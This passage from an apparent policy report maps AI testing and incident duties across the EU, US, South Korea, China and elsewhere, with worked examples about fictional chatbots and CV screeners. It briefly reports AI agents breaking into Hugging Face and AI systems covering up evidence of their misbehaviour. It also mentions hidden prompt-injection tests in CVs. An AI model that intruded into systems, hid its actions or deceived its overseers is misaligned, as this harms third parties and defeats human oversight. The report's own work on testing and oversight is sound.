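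The panel should order a new run only if it finds an error that recalculation can't correct. Otherwise an appeal would give the vendor another chance to pass by luck, as an uncounted resubmission would. The original result should stand during the appeal, marked as under appeal, because a vendor could otherwise suspend any bad result by appealing. An appeal against the agency's decision is a separate matter for the agency or a court.

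### From incidents back to tests

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Reporting matters to a testing platform because its staff can't learn from incidents they don't hear about. The law may set deadlines for companies' reports, but the platform should also accept reports from agencies, researchers and the public.

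A test report can't rely only on an AI system's own account of what happened. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. Investigators therefore need logs that the AI system could not edit.

Suppose ClaimGuide tells a woman who has separated from her husband, but still lives in the same house, that she can't claim. Staff should first try to reproduce the error with the version she used. Then they should compare it with the original test:

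- If the test included such cases and ClaimGuide passed, staff need to find out whether the questions were too easy or the product has changed.
- If it left them out, staff should add them.
- If ClaimGuide failed them and the agency bought it anyway, the agency needs to review its decision, because another test would not have helped.

If the chatbot answers 59 independent cases from a new set of questions without an error, staff can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such questions is no higher than 5%. Staff should run the same questions on other benefits chatbots, which may share the fault. They should report the scores separately from average accuracy, because reported incidents are not a random sample of what claimants ask. Some of the people ClaimGuide wrongly turns away will believe its answer and never complain, so the agency should also keep checking a random sample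 of live answers.

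## What risk-based rules require in each jurisdiction

Lawmakers sort AI into risk tiers by what a product is for, how capable its model is, how much its developer earns, and whether a government uses it. Each law combines these criteria differently, so one product can fall into several tiers at once.

Suppose Heron 4, the fictional model behind the ClaimGuide chatbot, took 2 × 10^26 computing operations to train, and its developer earns $2 billion a year. Heron 4 is then a "frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois. In the EU it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and South Korea's safety duties probably apply to it too. ClaimGuide's vendor has not trained such a model, so few of these duties apply to it. The vendor's duties depend on what ClaimGuide tells claimants and which government buys it.

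Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before testing the model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 2.4 × 10^25. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American states' threshold of 10^26, so the model would need a systemic-risk evaluation in the EU but no report under California's frontier law. Because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. A platform's capability tests would be useful evidence for that decision.

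### AI systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act sets few requirements for most remaining systems.

Enforcing a ban can also require testing. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, the ban also covers a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator would struggle to judge either point without trying to get past the safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, red-teaming for this purpose is acceptable where national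 law provides a defence, so a platform should confirm with national prosecutors that a defence applies before testing starts.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028.

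The 2026 amendments narrowed the Annex I group. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Legislators also moved most of the AI rules for machinery into the machinery regulation, where the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by August 2028. A platform that tests both factory robots and medical scanners will therefore report against two different laws.

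ClaimGuide is a borderline case under Annex III. A chatbot that only states the rules on savings is probably outside the list, but one that tells a particular claimant she doesn't qualify looks much more like a system that evaluates eligibility. A provider that considers a listed system too harmless to count as high-risk must document its reasons before selling it, and authorities can ask to see them.

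The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, but the Act gives no figures. Staff fixed ClaimGuide's pass mark of 86% before the run, which would meet the requirement to set thresholds in advance, but a regulator could still decide that 86% is too low.

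Once the system is in use, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the maximum is whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million faces a fine of at most €600,000. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%.

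Systems already on sale when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider first sold a unit of that type and model. Suppose ClaimGuide's buyer is in the EU and signs the contract in summer 2027. Neither the sale nor the November update, which lets ClaimGuide file claims, triggers the duties, because both come before 2 December 2027. The retrained model of February 2028 might trigger them. Regardless, the vendor and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030 because ClaimGuide is meant for a public authority. Vendors have a reason to release ambitious features before the duties start. A platform should keep a description of the design it first tested, since someone may later have to show what changed.

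Two other amendments affect testers directly. A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model must have a written agreement with the supplier that covers technical access, and breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. ClaimGuide's vendor could use such an agreement to get the platform's staff a test version of Heron 4.

The amendment on bias testing is less helpful to an outside tester. To find out whether hiring software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, testers need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects closely. The amended Act lets providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process such data when no other data will do, provided no other party receives or accesses it. Read literally, this condition would prevent a vendor relying on the exception from sending its labelled applications to a public platform. The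 platform would need synthetic data or its own legal basis. Without either, it would have to let the vendor run the test and report totals, which are weaker evidence.

### General-purpose models and the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must then evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

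The Act does not specify what makes a good evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Evaluations should measure what they claim to measure, produce results that apply outside the test, and be reproducible. Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and they may need versions of the model with few safeguards.

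Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a genuine search finds nobody qualified. A public platform could serve as the independent evaluator, which would make the second exception harder to use. Signatories normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, explaining the evaluations and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

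The code requires a first report on a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a major cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten days if it involves a death and 15 days if it involves other serious harm.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it gives a developer a good argument that it complies, but not a guarantee. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 states that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act.

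Which authority needs the test results can depend on who developed the system. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that these providers will report serious incidents to the office. ClaimGuide's vendor is independent of Heron's developer, so it would normally report to a national authority. If Heron's developer sold an identical chatbot, it would report to the AI Office.

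### US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow a rule based on how they use AI, regardless of the model's size or the developer's revenue. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses qualify, including deciding requests for critical government benefits.

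Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in building the system must review. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep it under human oversight and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to meet these requirements. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the AI for that purpose unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Small pilots can also be exempt.

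OMB expected that many agencies would have no access to a vendor's code or model. These agencies can instead query the product and study its answers, or give test data to the vendor and collect the results. A public platform uses the first method. The second is much easier to abuse, since the vendor sees the questions and could report only its best run. The agency keeps the documents and must be ready to show them to OMB, but it does not routinely send its evidence to a central laboratory.

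ClaimGuide shows a weakness in risk tiers that depend on agency decisions. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can't claim and she believes it, she never applies, so the agency never makes a decision about her. A lawyer could argue that giving the answer was itself an "action" with a significant effect, but an agency that wanted to avoid the testing could argue that it wasn't. A platform should therefore choose its tests by the harm a product could do and treat the legal tier as a minimum.

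### California, New York and Illinois

No federal statute requires private developers to test their models, and the federal process for covered frontier models is voluntary. Three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

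The three laws are similar. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk. The laws use the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds for catastrophic risk as Obernolte and Trahan's draft. When large developers release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further than the others by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

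The developer still chooses the tests and the thresholds. It could apparently comply with all three laws while reporting that no outside evaluator took part. But a large developer is legally required to follow its own published framework, so if the framework promises a test by a public platform before each release, that otherwise voluntary test is a legal duty for as long as the promise remains in the framework. In New York and Illinois, submitting an unreleased model for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer can do this without first publishing a report.

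*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed so far, and the report says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A public testing platform would be one way to do that.

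Deadlines for reporting incidents differ more than the definitions. New York and Illinois require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably concluding that one has happened. California allows 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger.

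The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone. Only the deception category could plausibly cover the break-in, and lawyers could disagree about whether a test of hacking was "designed to elicit" an escape. A platform should ask developers to report much less serious events than these, because near misses often reveal gaps in the tests.

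The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Heron's developer, which has $2 billion in revenue, could face an EU fine of up to 3% of that revenue, or about $60 million, for failing to evaluate its model.

Only Illinois would require an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (a stage before final passage), would require a large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises and without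 taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Heron's developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a lenient framework, while a stricter developer that missed one promised test would have to explain the deviation. A platform's result would partly fill this gap by giving the auditor a measurement that the developer did not make. The engrossed text also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but does not name a format. A platform that already exports its results in a standard format could offer that format.

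The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have together set a national standard in effect, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. For testing, the first view seems closer to the truth, because the thresholds and risks match and a single set of evaluations can supply all three summaries. The laws differ mostly in paperwork, such as who receives a report and how soon.

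### Colorado after the repeal

Colorado was the American state closest to the EU's model. Its 2024 law would have put a duty of care on companies that build or use high-risk AI and required annual impact assessments, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it.

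Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending, health care and public benefits. Developers must tell their customers about a product's purpose, training data and limitations. Organisations that use the technology must notify the people affected. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must also explain the AI's role in it, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider it where that is commercially reasonable. The law does not require developers or these organisations to do any testing or auditing.

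Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature assumed the department of law would need 0.4 of an extra employee and gave it $46,190 for the first year, which is too little to run a testing programme.

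The law also excludes a chatbot that gives people information or answers questions, if it is not intended for use in such decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. ClaimGuide could qualify for this exclusion while it only explains the rules, although a wrong explanation can harm a claimant as much as a wrong decision.

A platform's results would still have some value in Colorado. Companies remain liable under state anti-discrimination law, so employers have reason to test whether their hiring software treats groups differently before someone sues. Developers must also notify customers of any update likely to materially affect a product's performance. A purchasing agency could require the vendor to send the same notice to the platform's operators, who would then know when to retest.

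### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has one tier based on how AI is used and another based on computing power. "High-impact" AI covers fields such as health care, energy, hiring, loans and government decisions about public services. Its operators need a risk management plan, human oversight, and documents showing what they did. A company unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide.

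The second tier starts at 10^26 training operations and has further criteria for how advanced and risky the model is. Developers in this tier must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The Act encourages but does not require companies to assess how a high-impact product affects people's rights, and government bodies should give preference to assessed products. That preference may influence a vendor more than the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry also promised at least a year of leniency before imposing fines.

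In China, a provider's duties depend on whether its service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services that meet both conditions must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Authorities can order providers that break the rules to suspend their services.

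China's testing rules are unusually specific. Under TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, providers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a similar sample of permitted ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

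Publishing a pass mark in advance is good practice, and the limit on refusing harmless questions stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the samples are small, so a service that passes after answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions could have a true answer rate of about 8%. Many of the forbidden questions are political, so a pass mostly shows that a service complies with Chinese censorship rules, and a foreign regulator would learn little from it about safety.

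China's incident rules come from general cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, a network operator has generally had four hours to report a relatively serious incident, and an operator of critical infrastructure one hour. An AI company whose service suffers such an incident would have far less time to report it in China than in New York.

### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Britain has no general AI statute with testing tiers. Existing regulators apply the law on privacy, discrimination, medical devices and financial services to AI, while the AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' agreement. A British benefits agency would still have to consider whether ClaimGuide disadvantages disabled claimants, because equality law requires that of public bodies. A platform test comparing how ClaimGuide treats different groups of claimants would help, although no AI law requires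 one.

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025, under which companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. Singapore relies on existing law and on voluntary tools such as the Starter Kit for testing applications.

In all three countries, a test result matters mainly because a buyer or an existing regulator asks for it. A platform can therefore design tests around the decisions those buyers and regulators make, without waiting for a statute to define a risk tier. However, a vendor can decline any test that its contract doesn't require.

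### The duties side by side

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must test | Evidence due | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use or a safety role in a listed product | Provider | Technical documentation with test reports; incident reports | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028; incidents within 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
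| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Provider; independent evaluators under the code | Model evaluations; under the code, a model report | Under the code, report normally by release and incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| US, OMB memorandum | High-impact use by a federal agency | Agency | Test results and impact assessment | Before use | Agency's own officials; OMB on request |
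| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Developer, under its own framework | Framework, release report, incident reports | At release; incidents within 15 days | Public; state emergency office |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Developer, under its own framework | The same, plus a disclosure statement | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services |
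| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds | Developer; an independent auditor checks compliance | The same, plus an annual audit report | Framework and audits from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Public; emergency agency and attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Material influence on decisions in listed fields | Nobody | Product information and notices | From January 2027; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision | Customers and people affected |
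| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact use, or 10^26 operations plus further criteria | Operator or developer | Risk management documents; safety results for the largest models | Throughout the product's life | Ministry of Science and ICT for the largest models |
| China, Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Provider | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Assessment before launch; serious cyber incidents generally within 4 hours | Cyberspace Administration |
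| Britain, Japan, Singapore | No general testing tier | Whoever an existing law or contract names | Whatever that law or contract requires | Varies | Existing regulator or buyer |

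## Turning test results into compliance evidence

Of these laws, only China's rules set a minimum score for a product. Under the others, someone has to work out what a result such as ClaimGuide's 90.2% proves about compliance with a legal duty, and a regulator, a buyer and a vendor may each reach a different answer.

### From a legal duty to a stored result

A platform can connect a test to a duty in five steps:

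1. Staff write down the legal duty, with its article and paragraph.
2. They turn it into a claim about the product that could prove false.
3. They design a test that would probably expose a false claim.
4. Before the run, they fix the acceptance rule, meaning the result that will count as support for the claim.
5. They add the duty, the claim and the rule to the evidence record, beside the product version and the result.

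Take RoleSort, a fictional program that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and passes those at or above a cut-off to a recruiter. Hiring is a high-risk use in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 15* therefore requires RoleSort to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, and its provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires tests before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the product's purpose. Staff might plan the tests like this:

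| Duty | Claim | Test | Acceptance rule | What staff store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 15(1) | RoleSort shortlists most suitable applicants | 2,000 CVs labelled by two recruiters, 400 of them suitable | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 85% | Labels, disagreements, every score |
| Robustness, Article 15(4) | Layout and typing errors don't affect the shortlist | The same CVs in three layouts, with common errors added | Decision changes for at most 2% of CVs | Each altered CV and both scores |
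| Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Applicants can't get shortlisted by hiding instructions in a CV | 300 unsuitable CVs with hidden text | No attack succeeds | Attack texts, logs, time allowed |
| Consistent performance, Articles 9(6) and 15(1) | Updates don't make RoleSort worse | The accuracy test again after each update | The same rule as for accuracy | Scores for the old and new versions |

Suppose RoleSort shortlists 356 of the 400 suitable applicants, or 89%, with an interval from about 86% to 92%. RoleSort meets the accuracy rule, and the provider can print the figure in the instructions. Article 9 does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but a rule based on the interval seems to fit the phrase better than one based on the average.

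Mistakes are most likely in the second step. In this test, "suitable" means that two recruiters liked the CV. If both distrust career gaps, RoleSort can score well by reproducing their prejudice. The record should therefore include only the claim that RoleSort's results match the judgments of experienced recruiters. To show that RoleSort finds people who do the job well, testers would have to track the performance of new employees for perhaps a year, including some whom RoleSort would have rejected.

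The Act's wording gives designers limited help in turning test results into compliance evidence. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define the three terms in its title, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The line between those two often depends on intent, so a garbled CV tests robustness, while a CV with hidden instructions tests cybersecurity. Article 15 requires the Commission to work with measurement authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so a public platform could help settle these definitions.

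Some published guides go straight from the duty to a document or an engineering practice. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers yes-or-no checks, including whether a company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. RoleSort's provider could truthfully answer yes even if RoleSort had failed every test. The appliedAI Institute links software containers to Article 15(1) because they provide a consistent environment. Using containers is good practice, but an inaccurate model can also run consistently in one.

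Even after a well-designed test, Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to consider whether the product is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The platform can report that RoleSort missed 44 suitable applicants, and that 15 of them had a career gap for illness. The provider must still fix the product or explain why it would sell it anyway.

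### Duties that need other evidence

RoleSort's 89% score doesn't show whether its developer licensed the training CVs or stole them. Several other duties also concern what people and organisations do, which a test of the product can't show.

| Duty | What a test can add | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Signs of trouble, such as a product version missing from the provider's records | An audit of procedures, change records and complaints; interviews with staff |
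| Human oversight in practice | Whether a recruiter is able to overrule a score | Records of overruled scores; observation at work; planted errors |
| Lawful data use | Whether the model repeats personal details from its training data | Licences, the legal basis for using the data, records of where it came from |
| Information for users | Accuracy figures; whether employers understand the instructions | The instructions themselves; notices that applicants actually received |

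A button that lets recruiters overrule RoleSort doesn't fulfil the duty of human oversight if they never press it. To test whether recruiters catch errors, an employer could mix 40 invented CVs that RoleSort wrongly rejects into a recruiter's ordinary work. If the recruiter overturns ten of those rejections, human review catches about a quarter of such errors. The result applies only to that workplace, because a recruiter with ten minutes for each CV will probably catch more errors than one with ten seconds. The platform can supply the invented CVs, but the employer has to run the test.

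These kinds of evidence also support the test results. If the provider's change records are too poor to establish which version it sold, a high score for version 5.1 can't be used as evidence about the version an employer is using. An auditor should therefore compare the platform's version identifier with the one in the provider's files, which takes minutes.

### Who checks the evidence in the EU

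The routes to conformity are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, and they differ mainly in who checks the provider's work.

For most listed uses, including hiring and public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out what the provider must do: verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and check that its development process matches that documentation. No notified body takes part, so RoleSort's provider could file a platform's report without anyone outside the company reading it before RoleSort is sold. The report may still be more valuable on this route than on the others, because it could be the only measurement in the file that the provider did not make.

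Providers of biometric systems can use the same internal procedure only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it can demand more evidence or run its own tests. A public platform's report might make this extra evidence or testing unnecessary, but the notified body would remain responsible for its certificate.

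AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) apply this route even if the product also has a use listed in Annex III. The amendments also let notified bodies for those products assess the AI if they have already shown certain competences, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, or by late January 2028. A manufacturer may be able to avoid an outside assessment only if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

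The amendments also make the AI Office responsible for pre-sale testing of high-risk systems that it alone supervises and that need a third-party assessment. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it. To do this testing, a national testing platform would need to become a notified body or work for one.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment on any of these routes. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. If RoleSort kept learning after sale, its provider could document how it would learn from new CVs and which accuracy test each new version had to pass. The platform could then run that test on each version without anyone reopening the legal assessment, and a version that failed would fall outside the plan.

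### Harmonised standards so far

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that is written at the European Commission's request and whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law, but the Commission's request limits that presumption to the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still disagree, but it has to show what is wrong, so the provider does not have to defend its choice of method from scratch.

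The first standard came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies a quality management system for providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The standard will help RoleSort's provider organise testing and keep records, but it doesn't provide a way to measure whether RoleSort chooses the right people.

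Standards more closely related to testing were further behind in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public consultation, a computer vision draft was awaiting another vote, and the drafts on bias and data quality had not reached consultation. Danish Standards listed no general standard for accuracy, but the logging draft is "Part 1" of a framework, so more parts are presumably coming.

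This delay affects who assesses a system. Until standards cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, a biometrics provider can't rely on those standards to choose the internal procedure. Product manufacturers who hoped to avoid an outside assessment are in a similar position. RoleSort's provider can still assess itself, but it has to justify every metric and threshold. Even a finished accuracy standard may specify how to measure errors but not how many are acceptable, so platforms shouldn't postpone their own work on acceptance rules.

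The amendments also require the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws. Orrick expects companies to need only one set of standards for both. For a medical scanner, one well-designed accuracy test might then support both assessments. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but the law gives no date for the standards.

### What a sandbox exit report is worth

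A company that completes a regulatory sandbox can ask for written proof of what it did there, and the authority must also provide an exit report. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu) requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take both documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This helps a biometrics company that needs a notified body's assessment more than it helps RoleSort's provider, which assesses itself. RoleSort's provider can still produce the exit report if a regulator later investigates the system.

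The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) describes two sandbox documents, the written proof and the exit report. The written proof must cover the sandbox activities, the legal requirements that the authority evaluated, and whether the company completed the project. The exit report adds the regulatory issues, any serious incidents and the lessons learned. Neither document is an approval, because the draft states that leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity and that the documents do not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity.

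The draft does not require either document to include a score, an error range or the exact version tested, so a company could leave the sandbox with an accurate exit report that contains nothing a later tester could repeat. The simplest remedy is to run a platform's test inside the sandbox and attach the evidence record. A regulator could then see both how the company dealt with a legal problem and how well the product worked.

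The sandbox also offers legal protection that a test report can't. Under Article 57, authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the participant remains liable for damage to other people.

### Why matching headings is not enough

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one law or standard with those of another. Three well-known crosswalks each link two of AI Verify, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore's AI Verify combines process checks with software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance organised under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify them against it.

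Crosswalks help people find documents. If RoleSort's provider has already described its testing process for an ISO audit, a crosswalk shows where that description belongs in the NIST framework. Crosswalks also reveal gaps, such as a topic with an entry in one column and none in the next.

Suppose three companies each complete the row on testing. The first used AI Verify to measure how often small changes in the data altered its program's decisions. The second followed the NIST framework and documented that its program was reliable enough for one office. The third satisfied its ISO auditor that it had a procedure for validating products, with criteria for when to use it. All three can truthfully fill in the row, but only the first is certain to have measured how often decisions change, and it may have tested last year's version of the program.

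Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act. The Europeans wrote a separate standard, although the two cover much of the same ground. An ISO certificate may show that a provider is well organised, but it doesn't give the provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

To show that evidence is equivalent, a crosswalk needs to compare the claim, product version, test population, conditions, acceptance rule, date and tester. Staff should mark each item as the same, different or missing. RoleSort's accuracy result from Ireland and a Korean employer's requirement might match on the claim and the version but differ on the population. The employer would then need a test on Korean CVs, but could use the same definition of accuracy.

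Lawmakers can go further and make one set of evidence count under two laws. The 2026 amendments add to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping duties. These links are narrower than a typical crosswalk, but a company can rely on them in a dispute.

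### RoleSort in three markets

Suppose an Irish platform has tested RoleSort 5.1 on English CVs for office jobs. The provider wants to sell the same version to employers across the EU and in South Korea, and to a US federal agency. In the table, "reuse" means the existing result can support the duty, although the buyer may apply a different acceptance rule. "Retest" means the same test design can be used, but the test must be run again. "Not testable" means the duty needs evidence other than test results.

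| What the evidence must show | Employers in the EU | Employers in South Korea | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleSort shortlists suitable applicants | Reuse for similar jobs with English CVs; otherwise retest | Retest with Korean CVs and recruiters | Retest on the agency's own vacancies |
| Layout doesn't affect the shortlist | Reuse for similar CVs | Retest with Korean CV formats | Reuse if the agency accepts the same formats |
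| Hidden instructions don't work | Reuse | Retest with instructions in Korean | Reuse |
| RoleSort treats groups of applicants alike | Reuse in Ireland; retest where applicants differ | Retest | Retest |
| Recruiters correct bad scores | Not testable: each employer's records | Not testable: each employer's records | Not testable: the agency's records |
| The provider and user manage risks well | Not testable: quality system and risk file | Not testable: risk management plan | Not testable: impact assessment and independent review |
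| Applicants' data is used lawfully | Not testable: data records and legal basis | Not testable: the same, under Korean law | Not testable: the same, under US law |

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups South Korea's law with the EU's because both regulate AI as a product. A good European risk file will therefore contain much of what a Korean one needs. However, the accuracy result for Irish CVs is not evidence of accuracy on Korean CVs, because reading them is a different task.

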